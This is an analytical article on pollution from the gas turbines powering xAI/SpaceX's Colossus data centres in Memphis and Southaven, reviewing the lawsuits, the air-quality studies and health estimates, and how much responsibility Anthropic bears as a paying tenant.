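The turbines are still allowed to run. In late November, the latest development on Earthjustice's case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, was the 30 October ruling. Brown doesn't appear to have granted or refused the injunction, or to have set a new hearing date. The Fifth Circuit refused the pause but doesn't appear to have ruled on the rest of the government's appeal.

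Delay helps xAI because its agreement with the state gives it until July 2027 to remove the last of the temporary turbines, and after that there would be nothing left for an injunction to stop. In Memphis, removing the turbines was enough to end the appeal. Removal is less likely to end the federal case, because the NAACP is also asking for penalties for the days the turbines have already run.

Those penalties may be too small to matter much to SpaceX. At the maximum rate, one violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, less than half of what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX each day from December. The total could be far higher if the court counted each turbine as a separate violation. Almost all of the money would go to the US Treasury, and at most $100,000 could pay for projects that benefit health or the environment.

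The court has not yet decided whether xAI is liable. Brown's October rulings only allow the case to continue. Anthropic is not a party, as the NAACP sued only X.AI Corp. and its subsidiary MZX Tech, three weeks before Anthropic announced its deal. An injunction against the turbines could still harm Anthropic, because its chips at Colossus 2 have no other known source of power.

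## What the turbines do to people living nearby

Colossus 2 now causes far more local air pollution than Colossus 1, because of the gas plant in Southaven that powers it. Two satellite studies in 2026 found that nitrogen dioxide around the plant rose by about half after the turbines arrived. At Colossus 1, researchers found smaller and less certain changes, even for the period when xAI ran its turbines there without permits. No published study appears to show that either site has put more people in hospital.

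### How the pollution forms and what it does

The nitrogen in a turbine's nitrogen oxides comes mostly from the air, not from the gas. In the hottest parts of the flame, some of this nitrogen combines with oxygen to form nitric oxide. Outdoors, nitric oxide reacts with ozone to form nitrogen dioxide, often within minutes. Nitrogen dioxide inflames the airways and makes asthma worse. In sunlight it also helps form new ozone, the main harmful gas in smog, but this takes hours, so ozone often peaks miles downwind.

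A turbine emits some fine particles directly, because a little of the fuel doesn't burn completely. Others form downwind, when the turbine's nitrogen oxides turn into nitrate. Breathing fine particles for years raises the risk of heart attacks, strokes and early death.

Turbines produce formaldehyde when methane doesn't burn completely, and they tend to produce more of it when they run well below full power. Formaldehyde irritates the eyes and throat, and long exposure can cause cancer.

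Pollution controls can remove most of the nitrogen oxides. Injecting water cools the flame, so less nitrogen oxide forms. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* (Wittenberg, 2025) gives manufacturers' figures of 9 to 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides without SCR, and 2 with it, for the turbines at Colossus 1. Some ammonia escapes and can form particles. A separate catalyst removes much of the formaldehyde.

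Exposure also depends on distance and wind. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the extra nitrogen dioxide around the Southaven plant fell by about half within 2.4 miles. Periods when the wind was below about 7 miles an hour made up 37% of the observations but accounted for three-quarters of the increase. Someone living half a mile from the turbines therefore breathes the most extra nitrogen dioxide on still days.

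### The alleged tonnages

Most of the figures campaigners quote are for "potential to emit", which is how much pollution the turbines could release if they ran at their maximum all year. The figures are in US tons (2,000 pounds).

In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center used manufacturers' specifications to estimate that the 35 turbines then at Colossus 1 could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Wittenberg noted that this was far more than the gas power plant across the street or the nearby oil refinery reported. Fifteen turbines remain, and the county's permit now caps their emissions at 87 tons, so the estimate no longer describes the site.

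The NAACP (2026) said in February that Colossus 2's first 27 turbines were probably the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the 11-county Memphis area. In May, Climate Insiders put their potential nitrogen oxide emissions at more than 1,700 tons a year. As xAI added turbines, opponents raised that figure to more than 5,000 tons and put formaldehyde emissions at 47 tons, which would be nearly five times the 10-ton threshold at which stricter rules for toxic pollutants apply. WPLN News reported, based on xAI's own emissions data, that the turbines produce more nitrogen oxides than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas.

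Climate Insiders also compared the 1,700 tons with the pollution from 1.8 million passenger cars. That implies about 0.86 kg of nitrogen oxides per car each year, or 0.075 grams a mile over a typical American year's driving of 11,500 miles. This is close to the 0.07 grams a mile that US rules required new cars to average from about 2007 to 2017, so the comparison fits a petrol car some ten to twenty years old with a working catalytic converter. A new car should emit much less. But old and faulty cars emit so much more that the average for cars on the road is probably above 0.86 kg, so the turbines' potential emissions would equal those of fewer than 1.8 million such cars.

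### Measurements around Colossus 1

In June 2025 the City of Memphis paid for air tests at a church in Boxtown, a building in Whitehaven and City Hall downtown. On each of two days, a contractor sampled the air for 10 to 13 hours and tested it for ten pollutants. The city called the results "definitive and reassuring", according to the Memphis Flyer. But MLK50 (2025), a Memphis newsroom, pointed out that the city's own press release described them as "only a snapshot in time".

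The tests found reassuringly low levels of nitrogen dioxide, with every sample below about 25 parts per billion, compared with a federal one-hour limit of 100. But they were almost useless for fine particles. The equipment couldn't detect less than 31 micrograms per cubic metre, so it could have missed levels more than three times the federal annual standard of 9.

The contractor also didn't test for ozone. De Chant (2025) reported in *Air quality tests around xAI’s Memphis data center raise questions* that the wind was unlikely to have carried the turbines' exhaust to the samplers. The field notes record mostly southerly winds, but at the end of the first day the wind blew from the west, roughly from the data centre towards Boxtown.

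Researchers at the University of Memphis also found little change, according to their article in The Conversation, *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. They used xAI's emissions figures and a computer model that the EPA recommends to calculate how the pollution would spread to Boxtown, two and a half miles east, and Riverview, almost seven miles north-east. In the model, fine particles rose by about 1% and nitrogen dioxide stayed well below the national limits. Satellite estimates of fine particles showed no significant change after September 2024.

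The best evidence that Colossus 1 did little harm to the air depends heavily on what xAI reported. Chunrong Jia, the professor who did the first modelling, found no threat to air quality if the company's claims were accurate, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality*. He conceded that there was "huge uncertainty". The satellite comparison doesn't rely on xAI, but it tracked particles, and the main complaint was about nitrogen oxides. The researchers also say the city's tests confirmed their predictions for fine particles, but this is hard to accept because the samplers could detect only very high levels.

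A second university team did look at nitrogen dioxide. For TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, published in August 2025, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, compared satellite data from before and after June 2024. After adjusting for the weather, they found the average level in South Memphis had risen by 3%. The highest hourly reading had risen by 79% immediately around the data centre and by 9% in Boxtown.

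The 79% figure received most of the attention, but it is the weaker result because a maximum depends on one extreme reading, which an unusually still hour or a passing plume from another plant can change a lot. Fu and Sun listed traffic and the neighbouring Allen power plant as possible causes. Allen may have been running harder partly to supply xAI, in which case the data centre would be partly responsible for the increase. The average rose by only 3%, which is much closer to what the Memphis researchers found.

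Campaigners filmed the site with cameras that detect invisible gases. Tim Doty, a retired Texas regulator, reviewed the footage and supported their main conclusions, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). Such footage can show that turbines are releasing gas and where it drifts, but not how much of it people breathe.

All of this concerns the original 35 turbines. When Anthropic arrived in May 2026, Colossus 1 had at most 15, all of which had to use SCR. If SpaceXAI keeps to its permit, these turbines emit less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for the original 35.

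### Measurements around Colossus 2

The evidence from Southaven is much stronger. Qiang and colleagues used TEMPO, an American satellite instrument. Every hour of daylight, it works out how much nitrogen dioxide is in the air below it from how much sunlight the gas absorbs. They took the level within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted the level in similar places 10 to 20 km away, to remove changes that affected the whole area. They then compared 2026 with the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025.

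From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by 49% of its earlier average. In August and September the increase was more than twice as large. TROPOMI, a European satellite instrument, also recorded a sharp rise, more unusual than any it measured in 655 other urban places in the United States in any year since 2020.

Several details suggest that the turbines caused the increase. It grew as xAI added turbines without SCR, stretched downwind, and was largest in still air. The nearby gas plant in Southaven and the Allen plant would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it. Construction work at the site in 2025, before any turbines arrived, caused no visible rise.

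However, a satellite measures nitrogen dioxide through the whole depth of the lower atmosphere, so a 49% rise doesn't show whether the air at street level broke a federal limit. The nearest recently active official nitrogen dioxide monitor is 25 km away, so there are no official ground-level readings from the area.

It is also unclear how much the turbines emit. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used the same instrument to estimate their emissions. They rotated each image to line up the wind, then averaged the images over two weeks at a time so that faint plumes overlapped. When they tested the method on seven power plants that continuously measure their own exhaust, the results were too low, so they multiplied their estimates by 1.78. For Southaven, they estimated average emissions of 870 kg of nitrogen oxides an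 hour after February 2026, give or take 165 kg.

Qiang and colleagues calculated emissions of only 216 kg an hour for April to July. They got this figure by adding up emissions from the turbines on site, not from the satellite images. For each model, they used an emissions rate and the share of the time it was running.

| Turbines at Southaven | Tons of nitrogen oxides a year | What the figure is |
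|---|---|---|
| 41 permanent turbines | About 400 | Limit in the state's permit |
| First 27 temporary turbines | Over 1,700 | Potential to emit |
| Temporary turbines, April–July 2026 | About 2,100 | Inventory by Qiang and colleagues |
| Larger temporary fleet | Over 5,000 | Potential to emit |
| Temporary turbines, after February 2026 | About 8,400 | Satellite estimate by Gauld and colleagues |

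The lower estimate is probably closer. Over the months that Gauld and colleagues studied, the turbines without SCR had an average combined capacity of about 930 MW. If all of them had run at full power day and night, they would have emitted about 430 kg an hour at the emission rate Qiang and colleagues use, half the satellite estimate. Their emission rate is consistent with exhaust tests of similar turbines elsewhere. The gas deliveries scheduled for the site in late summer also imply lower emissions, of 181 to 309 kg an hour.

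The turbines in Southaven may be dirtier than the ones that were tested, for example if their water injection works badly. Monitors on the exhaust stacks would show whether they are, but Mississippi doesn't require them on the temporary turbines.

Gauld and colleagues also say that emissions were about 19 times higher than expected from the permit. That permit covers the 41 permanent turbines, so the comparison measures how much dirtier the temporary plant is than its replacement. The higher figure doesn't mean that the temporary turbines broke a limit, because they never had one.

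### Monitors at residents' homes

South-west Memphis had no government air monitor for more than a decade. The county health department planned to reopen one in June 2026. Its *2026 Shelby County TN Ambient Air Monitoring Plan* lists six sites, and the one at Riverview is probably the closest to Colossus 1.

Memphis Community Against Pollution and a research organisation, CEEJH, put low-cost monitors at homes in Boxtown, in the Westwood and Whitehaven area, and in Southaven. *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed* (Stephenson, 2026) reports that average levels of fine particles exceeded the annual standard of 9 micrograms per cubic metre in all three areas between November 2025 and March 2026. In Westwood and Whitehaven the average was above 15, and levels were over 9 nearly three-quarters of the time. MLK50 (2026) reports that ozone peaked above official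 limits about every five days, and that the researchers expected it to be worse in summer.

The health department objected that such monitors don't meet the EPA's requirements, so their readings can't be compared with the agency's standards. That is true for enforcement, but the researchers had first checked the monitors by running them beside official ones for a month, and the recorded levels are high enough to take seriously.

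The project's readings are good evidence that the air is bad, but they do little to show whether the turbines are responsible. The monitors weren't there before xAI came, and the report doesn't yet account for wind direction, which could help to distinguish a data centre's pollution from that of a refinery or a railway yard. The researchers plan to add it.

### Deaths and health costs

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the Southaven turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, a loss they value at $49 million. They modelled how nitrogen oxides move through the air and turn into nitrate particles, then applied the known relationship between fine particles and death rates. Using a newer study of that relationship raises the estimate to about 8.5 deaths a year.

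Both numbers leave out the particles that turbines emit directly, the ozone that forms later, and the effects of nitrogen dioxide itself, including asthma in children. If the higher satellite estimate of emissions is right, the 4.4 deaths would become about 18, because deaths in this kind of model rise roughly in proportion to emissions.

Most of these deaths would be among people living farther from the plant. Nitrate takes hours to form, so the model places half of the deaths more than 90 miles from the plant. Tennessee has 35% of the total, Mississippi 18% and other states the rest. The people closest to the plant get most of the extra nitrogen dioxide, which the estimate doesn't count.

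Nearly all of the harm comes from the turbines without SCR, which produced about 78% of the plant's electricity and 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Fitting SCR to them would prevent 88% of the estimated deaths. Even counting the health benefits, SCR takes nine or ten years to pay for itself on a new turbine and longer on an old one. It wouldn't do so during a temporary stay, but many of these turbines will later run elsewhere. Under Mississippi's timetable, permission for all the turbines with SCR runs out at the end of 2026, while some without it may stay. The average emissions rate of the permitted turbines will therefore rise in January 2027.

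Per unit of electricity, nitrogen oxides from the Southaven turbines do about 3.6 times as much harm as nitrogen oxides from the grid plants that would otherwise supply the power. But when Qiang and colleagues add sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the turbines and the grid plants do about equal harm in their main model, because some of the grid's extra power comes from coal. Connecting Colossus 2 to the grid might therefore mostly have moved the harm elsewhere, though people in Southaven and Whitehaven would have breathed much less of the pollution if it came from distant power plants.

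EmPower Analytics Group estimates that the permanent plant would cause $30 million to $44 million in health costs a year. The group opposing the turbines paid for the study, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). The study predicts that fine particles could increase by up to 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre in the worst-affected communities, about 6% of the annual standard. The law center compares the added risk of death to an average American's risk of being killed by a drunk driver.

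The estimated health costs of the plant with full pollution controls are nearly as high as those of the uncontrolled one because the two studies count different things. EmPower include directly emitted particles, asthma, heart attacks and missed school days, while Qiang and colleagues count only deaths from nitrate. The permanent plant's nitrogen oxide emissions should be much lower, but neither study supports treating it as harmless.

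### The claim that hospital admissions rose

The day after Anthropic announced the deal, Willison wrote that "credible reports" linked Colossus to increases in hospital admissions. AgentWiki's *Colossus 1 Data Center* makes a stronger claim, that studies have "established documented links" between the site's emissions and increased admissions, but it cites only Willison's post.

The most likely origin of Willison's claim is Wittenberg's article of 1 May 2025, which said that xAI was polluting an area that "already leads the state in emergency department visits for asthma". Wittenberg was describing how unhealthy the area was before xAI came. Within a week, Acton-Taylor (2025) wrote in the Daily Mail that the area "now leads the state" in such visits, and that the pollution was believed to have caused a "surge in asthma". Willison may have had other reports in mind, but no published study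 seems to show a rise.

To show that the turbines have made asthma worse nearby, researchers would need hospital records from before and after the turbines started, both for these neighbourhoods and for similar ones elsewhere. They would also need to account for the weather and for outbreaks of flu and other infections, which send many people with asthma to hospital. Memphis had a severe asthma problem before Colossus. In a 2025 letter opposing xAI's permit, the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (AAFA, 2025) used a 2024 report to rank the city second in the country for asthma emergency visits and seventh for asthma deaths.

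Individual accounts can't establish whether the turbines have harmed people's health, though some are hard to dismiss. Alexis Humphreys, who lives in Boxtown, told TIME that in July 2025 she had her first severe asthma attack in 15 years. Austin Dalgo, a doctor in South Memphis, suspected that the turbines were making some patients' breathing worse. The turbines may have contributed, because nitrogen dioxide aggravates asthma. But the average rise in nitrogen dioxide measured around Colossus 1 was too small to make a large jump in hospital admissions likely. A study of hospital records would be more likely to find an effect near Colossus 2, where the rise was much larger.

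### Boxtown, Whitehaven and Southaven

Boxtown, near Colossus 1, began as a settlement of people freed from slavery after the Civil War. Memphis annexed it in 1968 with a promise of city services, but many homes still had no running water or sewers in the 1970s. More than 90% of people in its ZIP code are Black, and the median household income is about $36,000. More than 17 industrial facilities in the ZIP code release enough toxic pollution that they must report it to the EPA.

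Residents had been fighting polluters for years before xAI arrived. They had helped defeat a planned oil pipeline. A plant that sterilised medical equipment with ethylene oxide, which causes cancer, had recently closed. Gooch, a resident who spoke out against xAI, lives less than two miles from the data centre, according to ProPublica.

Critics often add that Boxtown's cancer risk is four times the national average. Climate Insiders gives this figure without a source. TIME attributes it to a 2013 study and describes it as the cancer rate in south-west Memphis. The study came out eleven years before Colossus 1, so it can't be evidence about the turbines.

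The fourfold figure makes sense as an estimate of the cancer risk from toxic air pollution alone, which is a small part of the total risk. It almost certainly doesn't describe the overall cancer rate, because about two in five Americans get cancer in their lifetimes, and four times that share would exceed 100%. The University of Memphis researchers likewise wrote that residents were far more likely than average Americans to get cancer from industrial air pollution. That higher risk is still a good reason not to add more formaldehyde.

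The Southaven turbines affect a different and much larger population. Qiang and colleagues counted about 116,000 people, including 30,000 children, in the area they identified as having a marked increase in nitrogen dioxide. Two-thirds live across the state line in Tennessee, mainly in southern Memphis, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. Of all the people in the area, about 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line. On the Tennessee side, 93% are Black, close to the 94% that Stanciuc gives for Tennessee residents within five miles of the site.

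Southaven is more mixed and, on the whole, better off. In surrounding DeSoto County, a third of the population is Black and 10% live in poverty. Some homes stand within half a mile of the turbines. The American Lung Association gave an F for ozone to both DeSoto County and Shelby County, which includes Memphis. From 2022 to 2024, four of the area's five official ozone monitors exceeded the federal standard. The area had a smog problem before Colossus 2 existed, and more nitrogen oxides will probably make it harder to fix.

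### Noise in Southaven

Noise is the most obvious harm to people living beside the Southaven plant. Gaffney describes it as a constant drone, like a plane always taking off, and found that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle it. Residents blame the noise for migraines, ringing ears and sleepless nights, according to CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*. The mayor advised them to "consider selling".

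Selling isn't realistic for everyone, partly because a buyer would hear the turbines too. Taylor Logsdon's family pays about $500 a month for a house bought for $79,000, and she doubts they could afford to move.

Eggers (2026) reported in *Noise pollution from data centers is coming* that the noise near the state line may be reaching dangerous levels. Years of broken sleep can harm the heart as well as the nerves. The risk depends on how loud the plant is inside people's bedrooms at night, which independent readings could measure cheaply.

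The air permits at the centre of the NAACP's lawsuit don't cover noise. A court order to stop the temporary turbines would bring quiet only for a while, because the permanent ones will be on the same site.

### The unfinished water plant in Memphis

The complaint about water concerns Colossus 1. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI planned to spend $80 million on a water recycling plant, which it later left unfinished. The Tennessee Valley Authority and the steelmaker Nucor had also agreed to use the recycled water, so the plant would have reduced demand on the city's aquifer by more than the data centre's own use.

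Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer called the plan a "huge step in the right direction" in 2025, but worried about what would happen if xAI left. xAI stayed but stopped work on the plant once the data centre was running, according to a report that Joshi quoted.

Houston says Colossus 1 uses 1.2 million gallons of water a day. That is probably about 1% of what the city's utility pumps, so the data centre isn't about to cause a water shortage in Memphis. There is also no evidence that it has made the drinking water less safe. The harm so far is a broken promise and the loss of a project that would have helped protect the aquifer. Finishing that project would take another $100 million, which is more than the original budget for the whole plant.

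## Whether a tenant is responsible for its landlord's pollution

Anthropic doesn't own or operate any of the turbines in Memphis or Southaven, so its natural defence is that they would have polluted just as much without it. The company doesn't appear to have made this argument in public. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. xAI had already built Colossus 1 when Anthropic signed the contract.
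2. Without Anthropic, SpaceX or another customer would have run the chips just as hard.
3. A chip needs about the same electricity whoever is using it.
4. Therefore the deal added no pollution.

xAI had certainly built Colossus 1, and it makes little difference to a power plant whether a chip is running Claude or Grok. The argument therefore depends on whether anybody else would have used the building as fully.

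### Who else would have used Colossus 1

SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC in June that the capacity Anthropic uses "would easily be redeployed to other customers", citing a shortage of computing capacity, Cape Fear Advisors report. The lawyers were explaining why SpaceX didn't need to file the contract, so it suited them to make Anthropic sound replaceable. But demand was clearly strong. Google signed its own contract on 5 June, and the start-up Reflection AI followed within weeks. SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, also describes an April agreement to provide computing capacity to Cursor, which makes a programming tool.

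Google's contract is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google was almost certainly buying capacity that SpaceX had yet to build. Cape Fear Advisors point out in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Google wouldn't pay the full fee until October, and that SpaceX had until 30 September to deliver the chips. If SpaceX had already had 110,000 suitable GPUs running, it could have charged Google in full from July instead of giving up about $2.76 billion by waiting. Google also agreed to pay a higher price per chip, which suggests that it wanted newer ones.

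Anthropic had taken all of Colossus 1 a month earlier, so nobody knows whether Google would have accepted it. At the prices Google and Anthropic pay, Reflection's $150 million a month would cover roughly 18,000 to 39,000 chips. If Google and Reflection had replaced Anthropic at Colossus 1, they would have filled about 60% to 70% of it.

Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, reported for Bloomberg that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three linked data centre campuses, but the links to Colossus 1 were too slow. The site's ageing network equipment made the problem worse, and its mix of older and newer chips was another obstacle. According to Ludlow's sources, SpaceX wasn't making full use of the site.

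Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, concludes from this that SpaceX rented out the building because the company couldn't make it work for Grok, not because it had surplus capacity. The distinction matters little, since a data centre that its owner can't use properly is surplus capacity.

Bloomberg's report makes it unlikely that Grok would have kept Colossus 1 busy, but more likely that another company would have rented it, because SpaceX had decided that the site was worth more to other companies than to itself. Slow links to other campuses would matter little to a tenant that wanted to answer customers' questions from one building.

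Without the deal, Colossus 1 would most plausibly have stood partly idle for some months and then filled up, in which case the deal raised emissions only temporarily. If it had been half empty for six months, it would have used about 660,000 MWh less electricity, and power plants would have emitted roughly 200,000 to 400,000 tonnes less carbon dioxide. The true saving would be smaller, because idle chips still draw some power.

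The effect on local air could last longer if the replacement tenants never quite filled the site. The site has a large grid connection, so it might hardly have run its turbines if a third of it had been empty. Anthropic's heavy use could therefore account for most of the turbines' emissions, though their permit keeps these small compared with the emissions in Southaven.

### Renting old machines and paying for new ones

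The defence is much weaker for Colossus 2, because the number of chips is fixed only for a while. During that time, if computing capacity is scarce, one company's decision to rent some mostly determines who goes without and barely changes the total amount of gas burned. But a landlord that can rent out everything it builds, at very high prices, has a strong reason to build more. The shortage that makes it likely somebody else would have taken Colossus 1 also makes it likely that Anthropic's orders led to new construction.

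SpaceX was already expanding before its deal with Anthropic. On 30 April it agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile gas turbines and related equipment, according to Gizmodo's report on the SpaceX prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors date the Anthropic contract to 3 May. The companies were presumably in advanced negotiations when SpaceX agreed to buy the turbines, so it may have had Anthropic in mind, but it hadn't yet received any rent. By the end of June its computing capacity had reached 1.4 GW, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and it had built most of that before the deal.

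Anthropic's rent did not pay for the first burst of spending after the deal either. SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $12.7 billion in all of 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in August that it then doubled to $15.8 billion in the second quarter. Anthropic, which Bloomberg identified as SpaceX's unnamed Customer B, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, or about $1.5 billion, enough to cover about a tenth of the AI spending.

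Anthropic's payments to SpaceX have grown quickly. In the third quarter it paid about $5 billion, which made it a bigger customer than the US government, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. SpaceX's AI business made its first profit that quarter. From December Anthropic expects to pay about $37 billion a year. Before the cost of running the data centres, that would cover more than half of SpaceX's capital spending on AI, which ran at an annual rate of about $63 billion in the second quarter.

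The contract also helped SpaceX raise money from investors. SpaceX sold shares to the public weeks after signing contracts with Anthropic and Google. Fortune (2026) calculated in July that the two contracts could together bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and suggested that such deals might help justify its $1.8 trillion valuation.

These figures don't justify attributing more than half of SpaceX's expansion to Anthropic. SpaceX raised tens of billions of dollars from its share sale, it earns money from Starlink and rocket launches, and Musk wants far more computing capacity for Grok, so the company would have built a lot without Anthropic. But it would probably have built less, or more slowly, with $37 billion a year less to spend and one fewer large contract to show investors.

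The clearest case is the capacity Anthropic added between June and October. SpaceX didn't expect to finish delivering it until December, so at least some of it probably didn't exist when Anthropic ordered it. If the chips are at Colossus 2, as seems most likely, they need power from the Southaven turbines. Turbines without catalytic controls have been producing most of that plant's electricity, so extra demand there has meant running the dirtiest turbines more.

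Anthropic could answer that it would otherwise have ordered the same capacity from another supplier that also burned gas. This is a reasonable reply about the climate, because the net effect on emissions might be small. It doesn't apply to local air pollution, because people in Southaven and Whitehaven would have breathed less nitrogen dioxide if the new chips had gone to another state.

The new equipment will also outlast the contract. Cape Fear Advisors warns SpaceX's investors that the company is building long-lived equipment for customers who can leave at short notice. If Anthropic leaves in 2027, SpaceX will still own the chips and generators and will want to find another user for them.

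### Paying an operator accused of breaking the law

Even if Anthropic's money had made no difference to the pollution, many people would still think the company had done something wrong, and their view would make sense. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle can't excuse it by saying that the thief had another buyer waiting. That may be true, but the buyer has still paid a thief and benefited from the theft.

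The comparison is unfair to Anthropic because computing capacity isn't stolen property and no court has found that xAI broke the law. The turbines still at Colossus 1 had a permit when Anthropic moved in, so the dispute there was about xAI's past conduct. The dispute over Colossus 2 was still going on. The NAACP had already sued when Anthropic announced the deal, and Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) publicised the missing permits again in July. Anthropic then enlarged the contract, so it can't plausibly say it didn't know about the accusations.

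Anthropic also benefited from the conduct that xAI's critics object to. It paid a high price for computing capacity that it could use at once. In its prospectus, SpaceX says that it started the first group of chips at Colossus 1 in 122 days and at Colossus 2 in 91, whereas the industry normally takes about two years to build a 100 MW data centre from scratch. xAI saved a great deal of time by reusing existing buildings, but it also saved time by running turbines without waiting for permits, so Anthropic got its chips sooner.

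Another problem with the argument that somebody else would have rented the chips is that every tenant can make it. If Google and Anthropic both did, neither would bear any responsibility for a plant that both help to pay for. It is more sensible to give each customer a share of the responsibility. SpaceX still deserves the largest share, because it chose the turbines, decided which pollution controls to fit and could have waited for permits. Anthropic's share is smaller, but it has grown with the contract, and it is greater for Colossus 2 than for Colossus 1, the building associated with the controversy.

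### How carbon accounting treats rented computing

Companies usually report their greenhouse gas emissions under a standard called the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sorts them into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from equipment that a company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys and uses. Scope 3 covers nearly everything else that its business depends on, including the goods and services it buys from suppliers.

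Gas burned in Southaven is Scope 1 for SpaceX, which controls the turbines, and grid power at Colossus 1 is Scope 2. Where these emissions belong in Anthropic's accounts depends on what it is renting. A company that puts its own servers in someone else's building normally counts their electricity as Scope 2, because it controls the equipment, while one that buys computing as a service normally counts the emissions as Scope 3. SpaceX calls its contracts with Anthropic "Cloud Services Agreements" and supplies the chips itself, so Anthropic could probably put all of its Memphis emissions in Scope 3.

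California's disclosure law doesn't require companies to report Scope 3 emissions until later, so Anthropic could comply at first while reporting very little, even if it used more electricity than a rival with its own data centres.

The same tonne of carbon dioxide from a Southaven turbine can correctly appear in both SpaceX's Scope 1 emissions and Anthropic's Scope 3 emissions, so the scopes don't divide up blame. The carbon accounting standard double-counts deliberately, to give both the company that burns the fuel and the customer that pays for the result a reason to reduce emissions. The standard doesn't cover nitrogen oxides, so even a complete set of carbon accounts would leave out the pollutant that matters most to the neighbours.

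Campaigners differ on whether to attribute emissions from Anthropic's rented data centres to Anthropic. The Better Data Center Project do, and compare the total with the Scope 2 emissions of Google, Microsoft and Meta. Climate Power evidently attribute the Memphis pollution to Musk, because they rank Anthropic's air pollution above his company's and mention the SpaceX contract separately.

Counting rented sites as Anthropic's is the better method for comparing AI companies, because otherwise a company could report almost no emissions by renting. But a fair comparison would treat the other companies the same way. Scope 2 figures for Google, Microsoft and Meta leave out fuel they burn themselves and computing they rent as a service, while Anthropic's total includes about 2.5 GW of on-site gas generation. Anthropic also does some of its computing in Google's data centres, so both companies'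 totals could include the same emissions.

### What Anthropic could ask SpaceX to do

The blogger at 512 Pixels was right that a tenant doesn't control the site, but a landlord may do a lot for a tenant that provides a third of its revenue.

The easiest request for Anthropic to make would be that SpaceX publish how many hours each turbine runs and put monitors in the exhaust stacks of the temporary ones. This would settle a disagreement between researchers, whose estimates of the turbines' nitrogen oxide emissions differ by a factor of four. Anthropic needs some of the same data for its own carbon accounts.

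Pollution controls would do more for the neighbours. Judging by Qiang and colleagues' figures, fitting catalytic reduction to the uncontrolled turbines would probably cost several hundred million dollars, or less than a week of Anthropic's rent at the December rate. But the temporary turbines must be removed by July 2027, and new controls might arrive only shortly before then. Keeping the turbines that already have controls and removing the others first would be cheaper. The current timetable does roughly the opposite, and changing it would need Mississippi's agreement.

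Switching to grid power would take longest. Colossus 1 already has a large grid connection, and Anthropic could ask SpaceX to use the turbines there only as backup. Colossus 2 would need a new connection, which SpaceX is unlikely to get before Anthropic's first chance to leave the deal.

SpaceX accepts conditions from its tenants. Google could cancel if the chips were late, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), and Cape Fear Advisors add that Google could instead take fewer chips for a lower fee. Anthropic could have asked for a similar clause about pollution controls. Neither company has described one, and there is no demand for cleaner power on the public record. SpaceX's prospectus covers the price, the number of chips, the notice period and the ownership of data, but its account of the contract terms doesn't mention turbines. SpaceX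 didn't file the agreements, so they could contain conditions that neither company has disclosed.

### Whether the right to leave gives Anthropic leverage

Anthropic can first give notice in January 2027 on one agreement and in March on the other. SpaceX would lose a lot if Anthropic left. Once Anthropic is paying $3.1 billion a month, it will supply more than 40% of SpaceX's revenue, assuming that Google pays its full fee and SpaceX's other revenue stays at its third-quarter level. SpaceX would also have to find new users for more than half a million chips. Its lawyers said in June that it could do so easily, but the contract was much smaller then.

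Anthropic also has a credible financial reason to leave. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing and a charge for matching donations. It spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing, up from 48 cents the previous quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

But Anthropic may not have replacement capacity by spring. Its first gigawatt from the chip maker AMD should arrive in the first half of 2027, and about 400 MW from TeraWulf, a data centre company, late in the year. Another $213.8 billion of its commitments either depend on conditions such as suppliers finding finance or can be terminated, and Anthropic expects to pay only about 2% of that sum before October 2027. If it left SpaceX in April or May, it might have to ration Claude again.

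SpaceX can also leave, on the same notice and after the same dates. Stocktwits reported Musk as saying that the original contract might continue at a higher price, a lower price or not at all. If computing capacity is still scarce in January, he could respond to an environmental demand from Anthropic by offering the chips to a customer who won't make one. That threat is weaker than it was in May, because SpaceX now has much more capacity to fill, but Anthropic would have to take it seriously.

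Threatening to leave is also a poor way to bargain if SpaceX believes that Anthropic is leaving anyway. Anthropic's executives have reportedly told analysts that the contract will end by mid-2027, and SpaceX would have little reason to spend money to please a tenant with a few months left. An offer to stay would probably work better, especially as Musk says that Anthropic may want another 10 GW. A customer considering an order that large could insist on grid connections and full pollution controls before signing. SpaceX still has decisions to make about the larger gas turbines it has ordered and the new buildings it plans in Southaven.

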